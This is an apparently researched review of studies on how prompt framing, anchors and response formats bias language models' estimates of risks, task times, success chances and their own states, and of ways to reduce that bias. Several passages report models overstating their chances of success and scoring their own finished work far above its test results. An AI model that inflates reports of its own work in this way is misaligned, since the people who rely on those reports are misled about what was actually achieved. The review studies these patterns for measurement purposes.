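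That contrast arises partly because the models' answers are compared with an answer of 50%. If a condition affects 10% of people, any answer from 0 to 49% is closer than 50%. If it affects 60%, only answers between 50% and 70% are closer. The gap between the medians is better evidence that the models tend to give low estimates on health questions. A model that tends to give low estimates would look accurate on rare conditions even if it had no information about them.

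*OpenEstimate* found that models tended to do the opposite, overestimating its 178 statistics in all three areas it covered, which were health, employment and company finance. Both studies used the same American health survey, but *OpenEstimate* asked about averages such as weight and cholesterol, while Hobor and colleagues also asked how common conditions were. Raising or lowering all of a model's estimates by a fixed amount would therefore improve some and worsen others.

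*OpenEstimate* also compared models' estimates with averages calculated from small random samples of patients, jobs or companies. o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth than the average of five cases for 74.3% of the health statistics, 50.8% of the financial ones and 37.0% of the employment ones. When the average was based on thirty cases, these shares fell to 37.8% for health and 8.7% for employment, but stayed at 50.8% for finance. The models' stated uncertainty was only weakly related to their accuracy.

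These models had to give a full probability distribution instead of a range. In one version they stated its parameters, and in another they gave five percentiles. Stating parameters makes it easy to be wrong by a huge factor. For a skewed quantity with a median of 30 dollars, the model has to enter the natural logarithm, ln(30) = 3.4. If it enters 30, the median becomes e³⁰, or about 10 trillion dollars. The prompt warns against this mistake.

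o4-mini and GPT-4o each performed about as well with parameters as with percentiles. This is some evidence that format affects models less than it affects people. But the two formats could have produced different answers that were similarly accurate.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Some rare events are things a language model might do, such as writing dangerous instructions. A researcher can measure how often a model does this instead of asking it for an estimate, but ordinary sampling works only if the event is common enough. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that an event with a probability far below 1/n will almost never appear in n samples.

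A test of 10,000 replies that finds no failures barely distinguishes a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in a billion. The chance of seeing no failures is about 90% in the first case and 99.999% in the second. The result shows only that the probability is probably below about 3 in 10,000, the level at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Yet over 100 million replies, the more common failure would happen about 1,000 times and the rarer one probably not at all.

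*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by splitting the rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplying their probabilities. For example, five steps that each have a probability of 1 in 10, given the one before, make 1 in 100,000, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each step's probability roughly. According to the paper, distortions in such estimates mostly make rare events look more likely than they are.

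These methods work only if a program can recognise the event and the researcher can run the model many times. They can't estimate the chance of a pandemic or a war. For events in the outside world, repeated samples only show how much the model's stated probability varies.

### Asking a model about a risk

No published test seems to show directly how much a language model's estimate of a risk, such as the chance that a cyberattack will shut down a company next year, changes when the model gives it as odds instead of a percentage. The results from people make a difference likely, because models learn from text in which people give election chances as percentages and lottery chances as "1 in N". But the size of the effect in people is a poor guide to its size in models, because a model can write 0.0001% as easily as 5% and might convert between formats better than the public does.

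Jhang has used prompts that would suit such a test. They list the same eight probabilities either as whole numbers from 0 to 7 or as the matching percentages from 0.00% to 100.00%, so only the notation changes. A researcher could do this with a list running from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10 million, and add the lightning and newborn examples to half of the prompts to measure their effect separately.

Prompts often include other people's forecasts. A market price or a crowd's average forecast is an informative anchor, but a model's forecast is no longer independent of it once it is in the prompt. Suppose the crowd's forecast is 30%, the model's forecast without it would be 50%, and both are equally reliable. If the prompt includes the crowd's forecast and the model weights it correctly, the model's answer is 40%. Averaging that answer with the crowd's 30% gives 35%, which puts three-quarters of the weight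 on the crowd's forecast instead of half.

The intended reader can also shift a forecast. In a small informal test, one user asked GPT-4o for the probability that researchers would solve AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) before 2040, running each version of the question eight times. Telling the model to reassure its reader raised the probability by nearly 30%, whether the reader was a researcher or a policymaker. Eight runs of an older model on one question are only an illustration, but the error is clear. A company's engineers and its worried directors may need different explanations of a cyber risk, but they should get the same probability.

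## Models' estimates of their own abilities, speed and states

Researchers can check a model's forecast of how long its own work will take by timing the work, whereas nobody can check a forecast of extinction by 2100 for decades. Runtime estimates are therefore a good way to test how much models' statements about themselves depend on how the question is asked. These statements also guide decisions. Many models now work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A company might give a job to the agent with the shortest estimate, or call in a person when an agent reports a low chance of success.

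### Forecasts checked against a clock

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used 222 tasks, ranging from multiple-choice science questions to rebuilding a whole program from scratch. They gave each task to GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 in two separate sessions. In one, they asked the model "How long will it take you to complete this task" and requested a number of minutes. In the other, the model did the task without a time limit while a timer ran outside its environment.

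The researchers measured each error by the ratio between the forecast and the actual time, so forecasting 30 minutes for a 10-minute task and forecasting 10 minutes for a 30-minute task both count as being off by a factor of three.

| Model | Forecasts that were too long | Typical miss | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3.8 times | about 3 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 2.9 times | 1.4 times |
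| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 2.6 times | 1.3 times |

Forecasts that are too long offset ones that are too short in the last column, but not in the typical miss. Most of Sol's error comes from consistently forecasting too long, so dividing all its forecasts by three would remove much of it. Most of Astra's and Fable's error varies from one forecast to the next, so no single correction can remove it. People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

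Longer tasks did get longer forecasts. When a task took ten times as long, Sol and Fable typically gave a forecast about eight times as long, and Astra gave one about 13 times as long. Earlier models did much worse in a preliminary study that used only program-rebuilding tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast about an hour and a half for most of them, and their forecasts less than doubled when the actual time rose tenfold. Opus 4.8 still looked well calibrated, with an average forecast of 99 minutes and an average runtime of 85, because its runs happened to last about as long as its usual forecast. GPT-5.5 gave similar forecasts but finished in 17.5 minutes on average.

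Fable 5.1 answered zero for two of the 222 tasks, which may be what a forecast of a few seconds becomes in minutes.

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi timed four models on 68 much shorter tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a text, which took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's estimates were typically 6.1 times the actual time and GPT-4o's 3.6 times. These models often predicted tens of seconds to minutes for tasks they finished in under ten seconds. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, typically underestimated, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time.

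The opposite errors may be due more to the computers than to the models. Garikaparthi points out that the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer, and the prompt doesn't specify which one the model is running on. If every model gave the same answer of 30 seconds, it would be too long on a fast machine and too short on a slow one.

Judging which of two tasks will take longer requires neither a unit nor knowledge of the machine's speed. The models were almost always right about random pairs, whose durations often differed by a factor of two to four. On 26 pairs chosen to be hard, they were right 46% to 58% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. In 11 of these pairs, the task labelled harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 chose correctly in only two. Garikaparthi takes this as a sign that the model judges time by apparent difficulty.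 That may be so, but if all four models had guessed, the chance of at least one doing this badly would still be about 12%.

Effort can also be measured in tokens, which determine what most users pay. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) had coding agents predict their token use before they started, and their predictions were systematically too low. An agent that overestimates its minutes and underestimates its tokens would greatly underestimate its speed in tokens per minute. The two studies used different tasks, so it is unclear whether any one model makes both errors.

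Access to time information makes estimates of duration much more accurate. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Sol how long its finished runs had taken, it was typically off by a factor of only 1.07, because the record of each run contained timestamps and other clues. Without those clues, it was off by a factor of 5.4. When Astra was told to work for a set time and had a clock, it typically missed the target by a factor of 1.18, compared with 2.9 for its forecasts. An agent that finishes on time may therefore still be poor at predicting how long a job will take.

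### Whose time the question asks about

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested how much the forecast depends on who or what would do the task. In 4,100 separate sessions, they asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". To check for ordinary sensitivity to wording, they included another version that replaced "complete" with "finish", which should make no difference.

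| Change to the question | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| "You" to "a skilled human professional" | about 4 times as long | about 3 times as long |
| "Complete" to "finish" | changed by a factor of 1.11 | changed by a factor of 1.07 |
| "A skilled human professional" to "a human expert" | 1.03 times as long | 0.97 times as long |

Changing who or what the question was about therefore affected the estimates far more than rewording it without changing its meaning. Both models also gave slightly shorter times for themselves than for "a frontier AI agent", although both are frontier AI agents.

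The factors of three and four are averages over a particular mix of tasks. On short tasks, the models' estimates showed no speed advantage over people, while on long ones they put the models at about ten times as fast. For tasks that involve operating a computer's desktop, the estimates were shorter for people. A longer estimate for a person isn't a distortion in itself, but the size of the gap makes "How long will this take?" a risky question. If the model estimates a person's time and the user takes it as the model's own, the plan for a long project could be off by a factor of ten.

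The phrase "a skilled human professional" can be ambiguous too. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a program that runs code written in the language Lua, Fable 5 estimated 480 minutes (one working day) for itself and 240,000 minutes (about two years of full-time work) for the human. Sol's estimates were 240 and 250,000 minutes. The models' explanations for the human estimates sometimes named the person who originally did the work. These estimates may reflect how long it took to create such a program, rather than how long it would take to rebuild it with a finished copy to test against.

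Researchers need records of people doing tasks to check models' estimates of how long those tasks take people. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to estimate how many minutes an expert would need. On a set of software repairs that people had sorted into four time ranges, the estimates for long repairs were too close to those for shorter ones. On security puzzles from hacking competitions, the models ranked the tasks reasonably well but consistently overestimated the times.

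Some of that overestimate may arise because the recorded time for each puzzle is that of the first solution in the competition, and a typical expert would be slower. The prompts also included example tasks with times across the expected range, which may have helped the models or pulled their estimates towards the example times. Liu and colleagues did not test the prompts without these examples.

A model's confidence in an answer can depend on who appears to have given it, even when that should be irrelevant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that six open models gave the same multiple-choice answer higher confidence when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. The average gap was 18 percentage points when the models answered in percentages, and 27 when they chose from seven labels between "very low" and "very high",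 spaced evenly from 0 to 100%.

### Predicting success

Agents usually overestimate their chances of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. They turned reasoning off so that the models couldn't solve a task before predicting. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave somewhat higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve.

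*Blind Spots* (2026) found that newer open models also overestimated their success on command-line tasks, on average by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the models' predictions fell, but by less than their success rates. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their overall skill at a task, based on its description, were comparatively unreliable.

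There is less evidence on how the wording of the question affects these predictions. In the closest test, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 difficult software repairs. Another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success either before the attempt, after reviewing the finished repair, or after reviewing it with instructions to look for bugs.

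| Model | Actual success | Prediction before the attempt | After an ordinary review | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Looking for bugs lowered the average prediction by 12 to 15 points, but it also made the reviewers do more work. They took 23 steps on average instead of 13, and cost more than twice as much. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a small, plausible repair an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the code further, found that the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the repair a 25% chance. The repair failed. Part of the improvement therefore came from better evidence.

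However, the instruction seems to have made GPT-5.2-Codex more pessimistic whether or not a repair worked, lowering its predictions by 11 points on successful repairs and 12 on failed ones. Kaddour and colleagues found that a formula for converting the model's ordinary predictions into observed success rates gave much better calibration than the search for bugs. But the formula can't make the predictions much more informative. The model gave similar numbers to its successes and failures, so most of the corrected predictions would have to be close to 35%. Claude and Gemini lowered their predictions more for failed repairs than for successful ones, but with only 22 to 35 successes per model, chance could explain the difference.

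Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether models prefer their own work. In this smaller test, both models preferred GPT's repairs. GPT rated them 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini rated them 19 points higher than its own. The researchers describe GPT's result as self-preference and Gemini's as the opposite, but much of the gap may reflect quality, or at least a more convincing appearance, because GPT's repairs succeeded more often in the full set (35% to 22%). The experiment with identical multiple-choice answers is better evidence of a referent effect.

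A model's predictions partway through a task can depend a lot on how they are collected. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent for its chance of success after every step during software repairs, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Kaddour and colleagues showed the partly finished work to a separate copy of the model and asked it to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. Claude Opus 4.5's average prediction fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. Asking about soundness and confusion could have caused the fall, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

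A model's prediction can also fail to match the decision that follows it. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. The models could solve half of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, but its stated probabilities fell only slightly. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. Alternatively, the percentages Sonnet wrote may have been higher than the estimates behind its choices, much as an anchor may change the number a person gives without changing what they believe.

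The response scale can change whether a model gives an estimate. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) had models write code to predict risks in child welfare. Earlier interventions affect the recorded outcomes, so good code should try to correct for them. The researchers asked each model how confident it was that its code did so, once as a percentage and once as a category such as "not at all confident". In both formats, "N/A" meant that the code made no such attempt. For 331 of the 1,260 pieces of code, the model answered "N/A" to the percentage question but chose a level of confidence on the category question, so its two answers contradicted each other. The questions were also worded differently, so the scale may not be the only cause.

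Models' scores for their own finished work are harder to interpret when the prompt doesn't define the scale. After the program-rebuilding tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to score their work from 0 to 100, then compared the answers with the percentage of hidden tests the programs passed. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave themselves scores about 20 points higher than their test results on average. But the prompt asked for a score based on their "own sense of effort" and didn't mention tests, so an agent that completed most of the work could reasonably give itself 80 even if the program failed half the tests. The undefined scale can't explain the worst cases, though. For one large program, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both gave themselves about 70, but their programs passed 7% and 14.5% of the tests.

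### Time saved, speed and value

Estimates of human and AI working time often end up in claims about how useful AI is. The same change can sound very different depending on the measure:

times as fast = 1 / (1 − share of time saved)

| Time saved | Times as fast | Extra output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 25% |
| 50% | 2 | 100% |
| 80% | 5 | 400% |
| 90% | 10 | 900% |

A job that takes 80% less time takes a fifth as long, so a person can do five times as many in an hour, or 400% more. Converting time saved into speed magnifies small errors when the saving is large. If a model rounds a saving of 85% up to 90%, the implied speed rises from 6.7 to 10 times the original.

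Other measures of productivity differ in what they measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives the example of a software engineer who writes documents and code changes. Without AI, a document takes one hour and a code change takes five. With AI, each takes one hour. METR calculates the value of a day's work as √(documents × code changes), which rewards a balance between the two. Under this formula, the engineer does best to spend half of an eight-hour day on each, producing 4 documents and 0.8 code changes without AI, or 4 of each with it.

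One way to measure the gain, or "uplift", is to take the work the engineer did before AI and compare how long it takes with and without it:

uplift on old tasks = (4 × 1 + 0.8 × 5) / (4 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 8/4.8 = 1.67, or 67% more

Another starts from the work the engineer does now:

uplift on new tasks = (4 × 1 + 4 × 5) / (4 × 1 + 4 × 1) = 24/8 = 3, or 200% more

The third compares the value of the two days:

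uplift in value = √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) = 4/1.79 = 2.24, or 124% more

These are correct answers to three different questions, and it is a mistake to treat the questions as one. The figure for new tasks is the highest because it counts work the engineer would hardly have done without AI. It is also the easiest to collect, since people can guess how long the work they just did with AI would have taken without it.

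METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median worker reported being 3 times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected a gap, and explains it with the example of someone who spends a tenth of the working week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long to build without AI. If AI makes no difference to the other nine-tenths, the person's average speed is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times what it would be without AI, but the website may add almost nothing to the value of the week's work.

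Answers to the survey's questions about value were also noticeably inconsistent. One question asked how many months the worker would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked about the fraction of the value, and METR designed it so that the answer would be roughly one divided by the first answer. Someone who would have needed two months should therefore answer one half. Rounding may explain some of the inconsistency, because a person who would have needed 1.5 months should answer 67%, and rounding that to 70% lowers the implied gain from 1.5 to 1.43 times.

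All of these figures are respondents' own perceptions. In METR's early 2025 study, people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. Only about 2% of recipients replied to METR's emails, so the respondents may also be unusual.

Some productivity estimates rely on models' guesses of how long tasks take. METR discusses a calculation by Tamkin and McCrory, in which people use Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and models estimate that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. This gives a gain of 0.11 × ln(5), or roughly 17%. METR suspects this is too high, because people probably bring Claude the tasks on which it saves the most time. Errors in the estimates of human time could matter just as much. If the models' estimates of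 the time without Claude were double the true time, the real speed-up would be 2.5 times rather than 5, and the gain only about 10%.

### Reports of discomfort

Some statements that models make about themselves can't be checked against a clock or test score. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether a model's reports about its state stay the same when its situation does. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason, and the prompt didn't reveal that the task was impossible. With every action, the model had to describe its state and rate its discomfort from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress").

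In half of the main runs, the model could also use a tool called "reset_state". According to its description, the tool was recommended for "elevated processing strain" and would return the system to a neutral state, but it only produced a message that the reset was complete. In the other runs, a tool called "check_status" reported that the system was working normally. Szeider compared the model's rating when it called a tool with its rating at the next action.

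| Model | Change after "reset_state" | Change after "check_status" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

The average drop after the useless reset was 1.17 points, about a fifth of the scale. Further runs kept the tool's name and varied the text around it. A description that promised relief produced the whole effect, even when the tool returned a neutral message. With a plainer description and the original message, the drop was smaller for Opus and Grok, absent for GPT-5.1 and about the same for Gemini, so a new name alone doesn't explain the result.

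The models chose when to use the tools, which complicates the comparison. If a model calls for a reset when its rating is unusually high, the next rating will probably be lower even if the reset has no effect. The status tool partly controls for this, because the models also chose when to use it, but Opus used it only 10 times and Gemini 11. Running the tools at random moments would be a stronger test.

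A model might also reasonably report less strain after using a tool that claims to remove it, if it has no reason to doubt the claim. Szeider therefore told the models in another set of runs that the tool's claim was cosmetic and that their ratings should reflect only progress on the task. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell significantly after a reset. Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a clear result.

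Szeider offers two explanations. The model may write a number that fits the story of a reset, with no change in anything the number is supposed to describe. Or the description may change the model's internal processing and the rating may accurately reflect that change, as a patient may feel less pain after a sugar pill. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Szeider calls what the models rate "aversiveness" and uses the word only for what they write, without assuming that they feel anything. Under either explanation, the rating is a poor guide to how the task is going. Szeider also advises caution about claims that an AI system "reports being content", since a few words in a tool's description can change the report.

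Szeider suggests that developers run the same test on any self-report they plan to use. For stated confidence, they could give an agent a "confidence boost" tool that does nothing and see whether its predictions of success go up.

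## Ways of asking that reduce the distortion

An asker can try to reduce the distortion by changing the prompt, changing how the model works out its answer, or processing the answers afterwards. Researchers have tested several remedies of each kind, mostly on questions with known answers or requests for advice, but hardly any on uncertain risks.

### Telling the model to ignore a number

Telling a model to ignore the anchor is easy, but there is little evidence that it works. Jhang reports that Lou and Sun found anchoring persisted in the stronger GPT models when the prompt told them to ignore the anchor or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Huang and colleagues tried a vaguer instruction to think "carefully and cautiously". With it, anchors shifted Llama-3.1-8B's estimates on 36.8% of questions, up from 34.7%, and Qwen2.5-7B's on 43.0%, up from 40.0%. This instruction didn't mention the anchor,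 so a specific warning might do better.

Jhang tested a specific instruction to ignore an outcome rather than an anchor. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Jhang gave models 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and asked how likely each outcome was. In separate conversations, Jhang revealed one outcome, told the model to set it aside, and asked how likely that outcome would have seemed from the situation alone.

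Telling a model to ignore something can change its answer without restoring the one it would have given otherwise. When told to ignore a revealed outcome, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash overcorrected, on average giving the outcome a lower probability than they had given it without knowing what happened. At high effort, Gemini's estimates were about 4 percentage points too low. Removing the instruction raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 points but Gemini's by only 0.9, so the instruction caused little of Gemini's overcorrection.

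Leaving an anchoring number out of the prompt is safer, since it can't affect a model that never receives it. A program that builds prompts can remove earlier scores and sample answers. If the number might be evidence, the asker can ask the question with and without it to see how much the estimate changes.

### Reasoning before the answer

Huang and colleagues tested six remedies on two small models. The table shows the share of questions on which anchors shifted the estimates.

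| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Instruction to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Background facts, without the answer | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Second turn to refine the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Further training on unanchored conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Picking tokens by contrasting early and final layers | 37.5–38.5% | 38.0–40.0% |
| Two-phase reasoning | 24.7% | 40.8% |

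In two-phase reasoning, the model first sets out a standard for judging the question, then uses it to answer. On questions that asked whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor, this reduced the share from 38.3% to 19.0% for Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% for Qwen. But on questions with a number from a slot machine, the share rose from 29.0% to 33.3% for Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% for Qwen. There were only 40 slot-machine questions, so Qwen's increase amounts to six questions.

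Reasoning helps much more when the question contains everything needed to calculate the answer. Jhang's preregistered experiment with matched success and failure rates also included Bayesian problems. The table shows average errors and framing asymmetry in percentage points.

| What the prompt asked for | Error, Bayesian problems | Error, framing problems | Framing asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
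| Arithmetic in steps, then an estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

The steps have to suit the problem. In an earlier exploratory experiment, Jhang used a template that had models write a starting value, a shift due to the evidence and a final estimate, and told them not to copy a background percentage as the answer. On the framing problems, which only require a weighted average, GPT-4o-mini's average error rose from 13.7 to 28.5 points and Qwen3-8B's from 13.0 to 29.8, while Nemotron 3.5 120B's fell from 14.9 to 10.2. Even on the Bayesian problems, which involve updating a starting value, the template made GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B less accurate, though it helped Nemotron.

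Nobody knows the right steps for most forecasts. A sensible start is to have the model find how often similar events happened before, then adjust for what is different now. This gives the model an informative anchor instead of an arbitrary one, but these experiments don't test whether it improves forecasts.

### Stating both probabilities

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways to reduce the effect of gain and loss wording. They asked three models for advice on 32 scenarios, each with four probabilities of success, and ran every prompt three times. Without either remedy, the recommendation differed between the two wordings in 34.2% of comparisons.

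One remedy was to instruct the model to identify both probabilities and base its advice on them and the facts, however the prompt phrased the outcome. This reduced the share of answers that differed between phrasings from 34.2% to 22.8%. Repeated answers to the same prompt differed 7.1% of the time, so the instruction removed about two-fifths of the excess over that baseline (11.4 of 27.1 points).

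The other remedy was to give both the 60% chance of success and the 40% chance of failure in the same sentence, where the original prompt gave only one. The share fell to 6.7%, and the average difference in the risk rating fell from 0.363 to −0.010 on the five-point scale.

That success was almost guaranteed, because the rewriting makes the two prompts identical. The remaining 6.7% is about what random variation between repeated answers would produce. Rewriting is still useful because a program can apply it to any question with two outcomes, and two users with the same odds will then get similar advice. But framing may still affect that advice, since the new sentence always puts success first, and a version that put failure first might lead to more cautious advice.

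### Asking for several estimates at once

Averaging several guesses from one person can make them more accurate, and some researchers have tried the same with models. In Jhang's version, the model gives five estimates in one reply and assigns each a weight for how likely it is. For the birdwatching truck driver, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925%, almost the same as its single answer of 2%.

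The preregistered experiment separated the effect of asking for weights, which could change the estimates the model writes, from the effect of using the weights to average those estimates. Asking for weights raised the error by 2.75 points on the Bayesian problems and 2.05 on the framing problems, and raised framing asymmetry by 3.88 points. Using the weights instead of a plain average of the same estimates changed each measure by less than 0.07 points, so the harm came from asking for them. Jhang did not test why, but the model has to produce more numbers in a stricter format, which may leave less room to work out the answer.

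Weights can help. In a small development set of base-rate problems, weighting the estimates instead of taking a plain average cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's average error from 5.89 points to 0.88.

The effect on anchoring also depends on the model. Asking for five weighted estimates reduced Qwen3-8B's average anchoring index for random numbers from 0.946 to 0.338, but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.039 to 0.197. Asking for several estimates can also distort answers near the ends of the scale. When prompts revealed an outcome and then asked how likely it was, gpt-oss-120b's answers fell 10.7 points further short of 100% with five estimates than with one. No estimate can exceed 100%, so any spread among them pulls the average down. For rare events, spread would push the average up because no estimate can fall below zero.

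Jhang tested two changes to the way models are asked for five estimates, which were to ask for a single estimate first and to ask for the five in ascending order. Tested separately on four models other than GPT-4o-mini, neither change had a significant effect on average. The combination had looked promising in a pilot with GPT-4o-mini on four problems. Asking for five estimates raised the model's average error from 10.9 to 19.3 points, but making both changes reduced it to 7.3.

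### Asking in equivalent forms

If a model gives different answers to equivalent questions, at least one answer must be wrong. Disagreement could reveal an unreliable answer even when nobody knows the right one. Atta-Duncan tested this on 120 arithmetic problems with five systems. One method was to ask each problem in three numerical forms, such as decimals, fractions and converted units. Another was to use three wordings with the same numbers. The final answer was the value that at least two of the three replies gave.

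The numerical forms produced 122 disagreements in 1,200 trials, and the wordings produced 15. Only one of the 122 was a useful warning, because in the other 121 one reply differed but the chosen answer was right.

This test can't show which method is better on harder questions, because wrong answers were so rare that almost any warning would have been a false alarm. In the vote, whenever at least two replies agreed, their answer was correct. Three replies to a forecasting question will rarely agree exactly, and none can be checked when it is given, but their spread still shows how much the estimate depends on the form of the question.

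### Asking the model what influenced it

*The Self-Report Inversion* (2026) tested whether a model can report that a number has biased it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 30 questions that each contained a false figure, such as a claim that some sources put Senegal's population at 54 million (it is about 18 million). The models also had to list anything in the prompt that "could bias" their estimate.

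The models listed the false figure almost every time, although it had shifted the typical estimate by at least 15% in only 8 of the 60 combinations of model and question. The reports weren't necessarily wrong, because a false figure could bias an estimate even if it didn't do so this time. One of the AI models that reviewed a draft made this objection, and the next experiment asked only for things that had actually changed the estimate. The models then listed the figure 8.9% of the time when they wrote the list first, and 5.0% when they wrote the estimate first.

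The second question helped somewhat to identify shifted estimates. The model listed the false figure in 10 of the 24 cases where its estimate had moved at least 15% towards that figure, and in 15 of the other 336. Discarding every answer that listed the figure would therefore remove 15 estimates that had not moved that far and keep 14 of the 24 that had.

This modest result depends on how the reports were scored. Another Claude model judged whether each list included the figure, and counted only statements that the figure had changed the answer. When the researchers rescored 60 replies with a looser rule that also accepted possible influences, the figure was listed no more often when it had affected the answer than when it hadn't. In most of the combinations where the figure had an effect, the model had repeated it as its answer, perhaps because it treated the cited sources as reliable. The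 test covered only anchors and two models from one developer.

Asking for a list may have reduced anchoring. The average shift towards the false figure was 10.4% without a list, 5.4% when the list came first and 3.5% when the estimate came first. When the estimate came first, the list can't have helped because the model hadn't written it yet, but the request for it was already in the prompt. With so few shifted estimates, chance could also explain the drop. Asking the question again without the number is a more reliable way to find out whether it mattered.

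### Collecting words and mapping them to numbers

Another approach avoids asking the model for a number. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) tested a method that turns written answers to survey questions into ratings from 1 to 5. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program uses these lists to compare each answer with five reference statements, one for each rating. It then averages the five ratings, giving more weight to those whose statements are most similar to the answer, and rounds the result to a whole number.

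For comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 read the same answers and chose a rating. On 69 answers that the researcher had also rated, Haiku matched the researcher's rating 87% of the time and the embedding method matched it 65% of the time. A different embedding model reached 77%.

Vera Pichardo then had Haiku write 345 answers to match given ratings. When Haiku rated these answers, its ratings were 0.23 points too low on average, while the embedding method's were 0.08 too high. GPT-4o rated the same answers 0.15 points too low, so most of the bias doesn't come from a model judging its own writing. Haiku may also have written some answers too mildly for their given ratings.

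The embedding method had less bias but much more noise. The variance of its errors was 0.87, compared with 0.21 for Haiku. For an average over n texts with independent errors, the expected squared error is:

bias² + variance/n

For a single text, this gives about 0.27 for Haiku and 0.88 for the embedding method. Haiku does better until n reaches about 15, after which its larger bias outweighs its smaller noise. The embedding method could therefore suit averages over large surveys better than single judgements.

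This method is poorly suited to estimating risks. It was tested on opinions about products and services, and "very unlikely" can describe both a 1 in 50 chance and a 1 in 50,000 chance. Reference statements could separate these only if they contained numbers, which would bring back the problem the method is meant to avoid.

### Pooling answers from different formats

Someone who asks the same question in several formats needs a rule for combining the answers, and the choice of rule matters a great deal for small probabilities. If a model answers 1% in one format and 0.01% in another, the ordinary average is 0.505%. This is about half the larger answer, and it would hardly change if the smaller answer were one in a billion.

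The alternative is the geometric mean of the odds in favour, p/(1 − p). For n answers, it is the nth root of the product of their odds:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

Here the odds are 1/99 and 1/9,999. The square root of their product is about 0.001, so the pooled probability is about 0.1%, a fifth of the ordinary average.

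Each rule suits a different situation. If one of the two answers is exactly right and the asker thinks each is equally likely to be that one, the chance of the event is their ordinary average. If both are imprecise readings of the same underlying estimate, and errors tend to multiply or divide it by some factor, the geometric mean of the odds makes more sense. The second situation better describes one model answering the same question in several formats. It would also fit a unit effect, since units usually differ by a factor.

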